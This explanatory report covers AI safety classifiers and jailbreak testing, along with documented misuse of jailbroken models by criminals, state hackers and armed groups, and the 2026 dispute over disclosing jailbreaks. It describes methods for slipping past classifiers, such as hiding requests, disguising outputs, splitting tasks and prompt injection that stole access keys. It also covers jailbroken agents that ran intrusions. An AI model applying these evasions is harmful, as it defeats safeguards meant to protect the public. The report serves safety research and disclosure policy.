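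*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers, or filters, that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The system starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about what to block and allow. In chemistry, for example, the rules allow explanations of high-school material and forbid help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each rule. Other programs translate and reword the examples or combine them with known jailbreak techniques. Engineers train the classifiers on these examples together with ordinary harmless text. If a new danger emerges, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

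One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the main model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Checking only the finished answer would be too late, because users see the text while the model is still writing.

Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.38% of the rest. It stops nine or ten dangerous requests and about 3,800 harmless ones. If it wrongly blocks only 0.05%, the number of harmless requests blocked falls to about 500.

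Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests it blocks as a precaution. It set a larger margin for Claude Fable 5, a model it suspended and re-released in 2026, than for earlier models. The margin matters most in computer security, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block ransomware, other malicious software, and penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission. A classifier can't check whether the owner has agreed. Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

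OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. Users can retry a blocked request on a weaker model, and OpenAI gives vetted security professionals wider access.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

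Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a wide range of blocked requests, because making a weapon takes many steps and a beginner would need reliable help with most of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. This exaggerates the protection, since a real attacker could fill some gaps from textbooks or another model, but it shows why one answer is much less useful to an attacker than a reusable technique.

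Anthropic used the bug-bounty company HackerOne to invite 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic told them how the system was designed and which of the answers they obtained counted as successes. Real attackers would find it hard to judge whether an answer was a success. None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

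The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to use. Sharma and colleagues built an updated version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude did without classifiers and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the updated version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. But this test used a fixed collection of attacks, and the bounty participants had attacked only the prototype. The best evidence of security therefore came from the prototype rather than from the version with few added refusals and a low added running cost.

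In further testing, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design. One kind hid the request from the input classifier, and the other disguised the answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which didn't see the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that such attacks also made the model less capable. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. A better attack might reduce capability less, so Anthropic couldn't rely on this loss for protection.

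The new system reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This alone would have cost about 50% more than the older design, so Anthropic added a very cheap first check called a linear probe. The probe multiplies numbers from the main model's internal activity by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. The main model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

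final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

| | 2025 prototype | 2025 updated version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Over 3,000 hours of human attacks | Automated attacks | About 1,736 hours of human attacks |
| Result | No report answered all 10 questions | Over 95% of attacks blocked | No technique answered all 8 questions |
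| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |

The 2026 version needs 3.5% as much computation as Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design. They measured the 2026 version's refusal rate in a month-long trial on real traffic, starting in December 2025. On the same measure, their version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, which means much of the improvement over the 2025 paper's 0.38% came before the new design.

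The evidence that the new system is more secure is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. If the two were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the new system's favor about one time in seven.

The bounty programs also didn't include every strong attacker. Participants found no technique that got an intermediate version to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the program found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. No AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

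### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to get the first model to answer questions on biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second.

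For the first model, the team used a publicly known weakness that worked on 98% of requests. For the second, they had to develop a new attack, which worked on 89%. Someone who could only copy public jailbreaks would have succeeded against the first model and probably failed against the second. This is good evidence that at least one company had blocked the methods most people could find, although it rests on two models and the hours one team spent attacking them. Davies (2025), a member of the team, calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

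The improvement doesn't extend to every company or subject. Among recent models, some took the Institute about 30 minutes to jailbreak for biological misuse and others about five hours. One model that took five hours on biology took 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Davies thinks this explains why public impressions conflict. A company can correctly report strong protection against biological misuse while users post other harmful answers from the same model.

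More capable models weren't much better at resisting attacks. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strongest safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into building and testing them.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 basic techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester built another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in one subject, such as chemical weapons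 or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

These costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices. More than three-quarters of the attacks the expert chose worked on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

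The scoring was more reliable than in much academic work on jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judges against human labels for 600 replies. The judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successes, so the totals for the two weaker models are probably too low. A universal jailbreak had to work on most of the 72 requests, so a few failures miscounted as successes couldn't create one. However, nobody checked whether the instructions in the replies were correct, so the test measured whether the models complied, not how much uplift they gave (the ability a malicious person would gain beyond what was already available).

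An attacker refused by one model can try another. FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest leading models. That is true for abilities that all these models share. If only the best-protected model can help with a task, its safeguards matter even when the other models' safeguards are weak.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

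FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing before the model's release. According to OpenAI's system card, these jailbreaks worked for hacking, including long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The Institute often developed them within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

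The two results are compatible because the tests gave the attackers very different powers. FAR.AI used fixed attacks and deliberately left out methods that adjust to a model's responses. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this was not the hardest possible test. The Institute's experts could adapt their attacks, and they saw information that ordinary attackers don't have: the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the reasoning of the model that checked for harmful content, and its verdict on each attempt.

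Before FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks the Institute reported. The Institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems well protected against people who recombine public techniques, but not against experts who can study its defenses. The $14,000 figure is weak evidence of what such experts would have to spend, and neither test shows how long they would need without inside information.

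The safeguards are probably weaker against hacking than against the misuse of biology. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity ones. Many steps in a cyberattack also look like ordinary security work, so they are harder to block without blocking defenders.

All these results describe the models as they stood in July 2026 and may not hold for models released since. Even one update can make some safeguards better and others worse. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects.

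### Models that anyone can download

Most of these defenses work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the safeguard classifiers and cheaply undo its refusal training, and the developer can't patch copies that have already been downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute needed about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

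FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. The model refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy to write many of the test requests for its leaderboard.

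Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model by removing certain texts from its training data. The Institute describes early evidence that this can work without harming useful abilities, but it is still unclear how well it works in practice. In the meantime, safeguards on the most capable closed models can delay misuse until open models catch up, and that delay is valuable if governments and companies use it to prepare.

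### A partly published attack

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that it had broken the strongest deployed safeguard classifiers, from Anthropic and OpenAI, with an automated attack. It had told both companies first, and both developed specific countermeasures. The institute published a general account of the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* but held back some details of the method, all of the attack text and the code.

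Withholding the details seems to have made the attack much harder to copy. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. By contrast, the software agents rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks in 28 minutes on average. Those attacks were probably simpler, so the missing details explain only part of the difference.

The attack also showed the limits of earlier tests. By the Institute's count, Constitutional Classifiers had withstood over 3,700 hours of human attacks, with only one fully successful jailbreak. This was good evidence that the classifiers could resist the people who took part, but much weaker evidence that they could resist a team with months to develop a new method. The Institute did have an advantage over criminals, because the companies had agreed not to close its accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic could have learned all this privately,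 but publication let other developers learn that judging each conversation separately isn't enough, and that they should also look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

### Papers, bounties and private tests

Public research influenced Anthropic's first classifiers. Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks for the training data. They also built their automated test partly from published attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking. Many-shot jailbreaking worked on models without classifiers, but none of the successful bounty reports relied on it.

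Companies also block individual prompts that spread widely. Timm and colleagues expected this to make exact copies of public jailbreaks less effective, so they usually rewrote them while keeping the underlying idea. On two of the four models, the rewritten versions still worked hundreds of times. Publishing a prompt may therefore lead companies to block it without addressing the weakness it exploits.

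Bug bounties revealed problems in the actual product that a general paper would have missed. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak of the 2025 prototype resulted from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had raised an alarm. Bounties also produce training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested their linear probes on about 7,000 conversations from human attackers, using only attackers whose conversations had never gone into training, which implies that other attackers' conversations had.

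Private testing seems to have contributed most to the newest systems. Anthropic replaced its 2025 design because its own testing program found weaknesses. It also thanks FAR.AI and government testers in Britain and the United States for attacking various versions. OpenAI brought in four private testing organizations more than a month before releasing GPT-5.6 and gave them detailed information about its safeguards. It also used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model initially solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI's fixes.

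These categories overlap because private testers read public papers and many also write them, so nobody outside the companies can say what share of the improvement came from each source.

Still, the leaderboard shows that publication wasn't sufficient for strong safeguards, though it may have been necessary. All four companies could read the same papers, but two had models that failed against attacks built largely from public techniques. Davies credits companies' effort and investment, which fits this result. According to FAR.AI's announcement, the defenses the weaker models lacked were already public and in use at other companies.

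Publishing test results can therefore help even when the attacks are old. FAR.AI gave the companies its full report before release and removed operational details from the public version. Private tests might have found the same flaws, but customers would not have learned that one model cost $58 to break while another withstood every attack in the test.

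## Who has used published attacks outside research

Criminals, spies and armed groups have all used jailbreaks, but it is much harder to show that any of them learned a technique from a paper, because investigators rarely find out where an attacker learned it. Artists who want to keep AI companies from imitating their work can also read attack papers.

### Simple tricks against deployed classifiers

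In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in real attacks. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector uses image classifiers to recognize copied logos and login forms, and sends pages it can't classify with confidence to human analysts. In July 2022 there were 9,174 such pages. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of them and picked out 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector. The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, or had restyled the company's name or left it out. Anyone with an image editor can do this,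 and phishers have used similar tricks for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't be certain that no attacker computed a gradient. Their sample would also miss any fully successful adversarial example, because the detector would have classified the page as harmless with high confidence and not sent it to analysts. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and often work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

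Two more of their case studies help explain why attackers might prefer simple methods. On Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behavior before a content classifier matters. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check blocked them. The check for automated activity would probably stop black-box attacks that rely on many quick queries.

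The other case was a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams evaded every detector. The winning team, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries but took until the 42nd and last day. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the time and expertise that people put into it.

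Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that calculating an adversarial example takes criminals little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. A paper with a better algorithm therefore saves them little work.

Later cases also involve simple methods. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that hackers put a fake request about nuclear weapons into a malicious script, apparently to trigger the safety filter of an AI tool examining the script. This attack on an AI defense did not require computing gradients.

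Prompt injection is the clearest case of criminals using a kind of attack that researchers had already described. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and obtained from it the vendor's access keys for several AI services. The criminal then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. People demonstrated prompt injection on social media in 2022, and Kai Greshake and colleagues described attacks through outside text in a 2023 paper. Anthropic doesn't say where the criminal learned the technique.

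### Jailbreaks used by criminals and armed groups

Jailbreaks are easier to reuse than image attacks, because anyone who can copy and paste text can try one.

The fullest account of terrorists using published attacks on machine learning comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarizes her findings. The former members said both of the group's factions had set up AI units, which used ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other chatbots to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosives. When a chatbot refused, trained members worked around the refusal, asked outside trainers for help or switched accounts.

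Foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, came to Boko Haram's camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to jailbreak chatbots. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a workshop where dozens of members watched a demonstration on a big screen. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Islamic State has reportedly offered such training since 2023. The source of the trainers' methods is unknown, but hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely on social media by then, so the trainers wouldn't have needed a research paper.

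It is also unclear how much the chatbots helped. Former members described more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but Juelich didn't measure how much AI contributed or claim that it had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The Decoder reports that one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could cross trenches, and that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

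CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* warns that claims about AI and terrorism often rest on worst-case speculation. Juelich's interviews are better evidence than such speculation, although they rely on the memories of former members of the group. The interviews cover AI use up to mid-2025, so they don't show whether the same methods would defeat the strongest safeguards of 2026.

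A Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim apparently relied on trial and error and a leaked document to build a hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes his activity, based on research by the security company Cato Networks. In March 2026 Trim posted six ways of jailbreaking Claude on a Russian-language forum, and another user confirmed them. By late June he was advertising the tool, which scans websites for security flaws and uses an access key that he said had cost $4. He said he had based its main prompt on leaked instructions that Anthropic gives to Claude Fable 5. The article mentions no research paper. Trim's claims about how well his methods work are partly advertising.

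Government-backed hackers have also manipulated Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fortune (2025) reports that the group got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations.

Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer but was less consistent when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces.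 Researchers have also described this weakness, but anyone whose request is refused might think of splitting it up without reading the research. Anthropic doesn't say how either actor got the idea.

Only one of these cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This fits the evidence that newer safeguards are stronger, though these models were available for only part of the period.

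In November 2026 the security company Malbear Labs published the records of an AI agent that had attacked a European telecom company and 13 organizations hosted on its systems. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agent ran on a jailbroken DeepSeek model and that its transcripts contained no refusals. The origin of the jailbreak is unknown. The agent claimed to have reached millions of patient records, but Malbear doesn't say whether it checked this with the victims.

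The agent broke into the company's systems through known flaws in ordinary software, including one from 2013 and another that the vendor had fixed in August. Investigators could identify these flaws because each has a number in a public catalog. Jailbreaks have no comparable catalog, which is one reason they are hard to trace to a publication.

### Indirect help

It may not always be clear whether a jailbreak came from a paper or from social media. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from online communities and other public sources in 2022 and 2023 and analyzed them in a paper. FAR.AI drew on both papers and forums for its leaderboard. A hobbyist can come up with a technique, researchers can make it more reliable, and forum users can then share the improved version without mentioning the research.

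Published code saves attackers work. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 51% of 88 recent papers on attacks and defenses had released their code. Attackers can also use benchmarks to see which methods work best on which models. There is no documented case of criminals using code from a jailbreak paper, but Anthropic found that several groups used publicly available hacking frameworks, such as PentAGI, in which AI agents carry out many steps of an attack. These frameworks are software tools, not attack papers, but their use shows that criminals will take up public code when it saves them work.

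In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks developed on open models can also work on closed ones. Criminals could use this method, but none of the cases above clearly involved it. Using an open model directly is easier. Trim's tutorial recommended switching to other companies' models when Claude kept refusing.

AI agents may make published attacks more useful to people who never read the papers. *Claudini* (2026) found that agents searching for new attacks on language models did significantly worse without a library of published methods. This help would be hard to trace, because the person using the agent might not know which papers it had relied on. Defenders can use the same agents to test their own systems.

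### Cloaked pictures

Some people use published attacks to protect themselves. Image generators can learn to imitate an artist from a few pictures. In 2023 Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a free program that makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it online. The changes are meant to mislead a generator about the artist's style.

Glaze first makes a copy, s, of the artist's picture x in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then looks for a small change δ that minimizes

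‖F(x + δ) − F(s)‖² + α·max(d(x, x + δ) − p, 0).

F converts a picture into the internal numbers that a generator uses to represent it. The first term is small when the generator represents the altered picture much like the Van Gogh version. The second term penalizes a visible difference d greater than the limit p, and α sets the size of the penalty. Szegedy's group used the same kind of calculation to make a classifier label a picture of a dog as an ostrich.

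Nightshade, which the same laboratory released in 2024, uses data poisoning to discourage companies from training on pictures without permission. A poisoned picture may look like a dog to people but like a cat to the model. If a company trains on enough of these pictures with the caption "dog", its generator draws cats when users ask for dogs. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt a leading open model's output for one prompt. People have downloaded the two programs millions of times and used them far more than most academic attacks.

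Researchers soon attacked both tools. In 2024 Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Carlini and Tramèr showed that people could get around Glaze and similar tools with simple, widely available methods, such as enlarging the picture with ordinary software. In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which recognized pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of the protection.

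Artists are in a weak position because they have to commit first. Once a picture is online, anyone can save it and wait for a better way to remove the cloak, and a new version of Glaze can't protect copies already saved. By Goodfellow's reasoning, the person training the model has the easier task. Nightshade's designers reply that the tool only has to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to use than licensed ones. That aim is more realistic, but there is little public evidence that Nightshade has changed what companies do.

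The papers that broke tools like Glaze helped people who want to imitate artists, but they also warned artists that the protection might not last. An artist who knows Glaze's limits may post fewer or smaller pictures. This is the usual argument for publishing attacks, but here the people who lose protection are individuals with no security team.

### Membership tests in copyright disputes

Authors and publishers want to know whether AI companies trained on their work, and membership inference seems designed to tell them. In 2025 Sruly Rosenblat, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly's publishing company. They showed a model a passage and paraphrases of it, and asked which version was the original. On paywalled text, GPT-4o's answers separated books it could have seen from newer ones with an AUC of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5.

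The two groups of books differed in age, the flaw that had made earlier tests on language models misleading. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers ran the same test on GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ended at the same time. It scored close to 0.5, which suggests that age wasn't the main cause. But GPT-4o Mini is a smaller model and may have memorized less.

In 2024, Jie Zhang, Tramèr and colleagues argued that such tests can't prove that a company used a particular work. A court would need to know the test's false-positive rate, and for a published book there is rarely suitable unseen text to measure it on.

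An author who plans ahead can solve this problem. She could write 1,000 random sentences, pick one at random, hide it on her website and keep the other 999 secret. If a model later predicts the published sentence better than any of the others, the probability that this happened by luck is 1 in 1,000. The method doesn't work for books already in circulation, and a company might filter out the strange sentence before training.

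Long word-for-word copies are also strong evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce them by coincidence. The New York Times included 100 examples of copied text in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The court cited research showing that models can memorize training data and that people can extract it. Published attacks thus helped a court understand the technology, though the evidence came from extraction rather than membership inference.

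Company records can make both methods unnecessary. In 2025, Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The authors who sued relied on evidence that the company had downloaded the books. A membership test may be most useful earlier, when an author is deciding whether to sue.

### What missing evidence can show

None of the criminal or terrorist cases above has a confirmed link to an attack paper. How much this means depends on whether anyone would have noticed such a link. Suppose papers contributed to half of all cases, but investigators could trace the link in only a tenth of those. They would then have a 5% chance of finding a link in each case, and about a 60% chance of finding none in ten cases.

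Investigators also see only a small part of what happens. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. The company says its examples aren't typical. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, observed that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them, and warned that companies would stop sharing such findings without incentives or a legal requirement.

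Misuse of models that people run on their own computers is even harder to detect. Malbear found the telecom attacker's files only because the attacker had left a folder open to the internet. Juelich says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she was able to conduct her interviews because she had worked on the subject for almost a decade. Attackers who leave files exposed or use accounts that a company can monitor are probably easier to catch than careful ones, so the known cases may make attackers look less sophisticated than they are.

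The lack of known cases is more informative for some attacks than for others. Phishers have had access to papers on adversarial images for over ten years, but blurring a logo is easier, so there is good reason to think that few of them use gradient-based attacks. It is less certain that membership inference and hidden backdoors are rarely used, since successful attacks of either kind may never be discovered.

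Misuse of jailbreaks is well documented, but where the people misusing them got the techniques is uncertain. Developers could investigate this better than anyone else, because they may still have the text and date of each attempt. If a technique became common on their systems only after a paper described it, that would be fairly strong evidence that people took it from the paper. If criminals had already been using it for months, the paper would be much less responsible for the misuse.

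## How jailbreaks are reported and disclosed in 2026

Coordinated disclosure is well established for ordinary software flaws, but researchers who break a deployed model's safeguards have no agreed way to report it. This became a public problem in June 2026, when one report led the US government to restrict a leading AI model three days after its release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a small group of organizations that defend software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its staff, private testers and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards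 before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Feedbagel's news summary, *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*, says Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share its report.

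At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control order to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and that the government feared military intelligence services in countries such as Russia and China could use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script to see when he would lose access, which happened at 9:59 p.m.

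On June 26 the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safeguard classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model.

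The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would resist an adaptive attack. Anthropic also reports that the government's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a suspension.

### Conflicting accounts of the report

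Few outsiders have read Amazon's report, so the public has to rely on people with an interest in how others see it.

Anthropic mainly argues that the technique gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. If these tests were fair, they show that the results in the report were not dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because someone might have used it on harder software to get results that only Fable 5 could produce. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Fable 5.

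Katie Moussouris, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, denies that there was any bypass. Moussouris, who coauthored the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but agreed to make routine repairs. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

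Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, since defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software. The descriptions of the output may differ partly in emphasis. A script that tests a repair usually has to trigger the original flaw, so the same few lines of code can serve as a safety check or demonstrate an attack.

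Each party had something to gain or lose. Anthropic wanted its best products back on the market and ran the comparison tests itself. Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. But her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities, and she serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose decision she was criticizing. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, according to AInauten's *What Anthropic’s Fable 5 Ban Reveals About AI National Security Risks*. Amazon therefore had a reason to want Fable 5 to succeed, which makes its warning more credible, but it also builds competing models.

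Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real reason for the order, saying that the administration had made no secret of its "hostility toward Anthropic", CyberScoop reports. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Most of them probably hadn't read Amazon's report, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. Their letter is good evidence that defenders wanted the models, but little evidence of whether the report described a real danger.

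Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behavior would only weaken the model for defenders. The new classifier blocked the technique, but it also raised more false alarms, so she was partly right. In July she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

The response to a more serious finding a few weeks later was milder. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July, after the government lifted its limits on access, even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal hacking jailbreaks. OpenAI had advance warning of these jailbreaks, but it is still difficult to find a consistent standard that would justify both suspending Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak and allowing the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

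### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic responded by drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Experts can work much faster, or novices get expert-level results |
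| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted person keeps it confidential | Already public |

The total score places a jailbreak at one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise, a developer may not lower the calculated level but may raise it, for example if there is no quick fix or the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

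Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in popular logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored high for capability gain because the attacker would have gained a great deal. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

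A jailbreak's severity rating can change over time. One rated critical this month might be rated informational in a year, once weaker or open models have caught up. Publication can raise the rating, because it moves a confidential technique from the bottom of the discoverability axis to the top. Delaying publication therefore keeps the technique obscure while it is most valuable and gives the developer time to block it.

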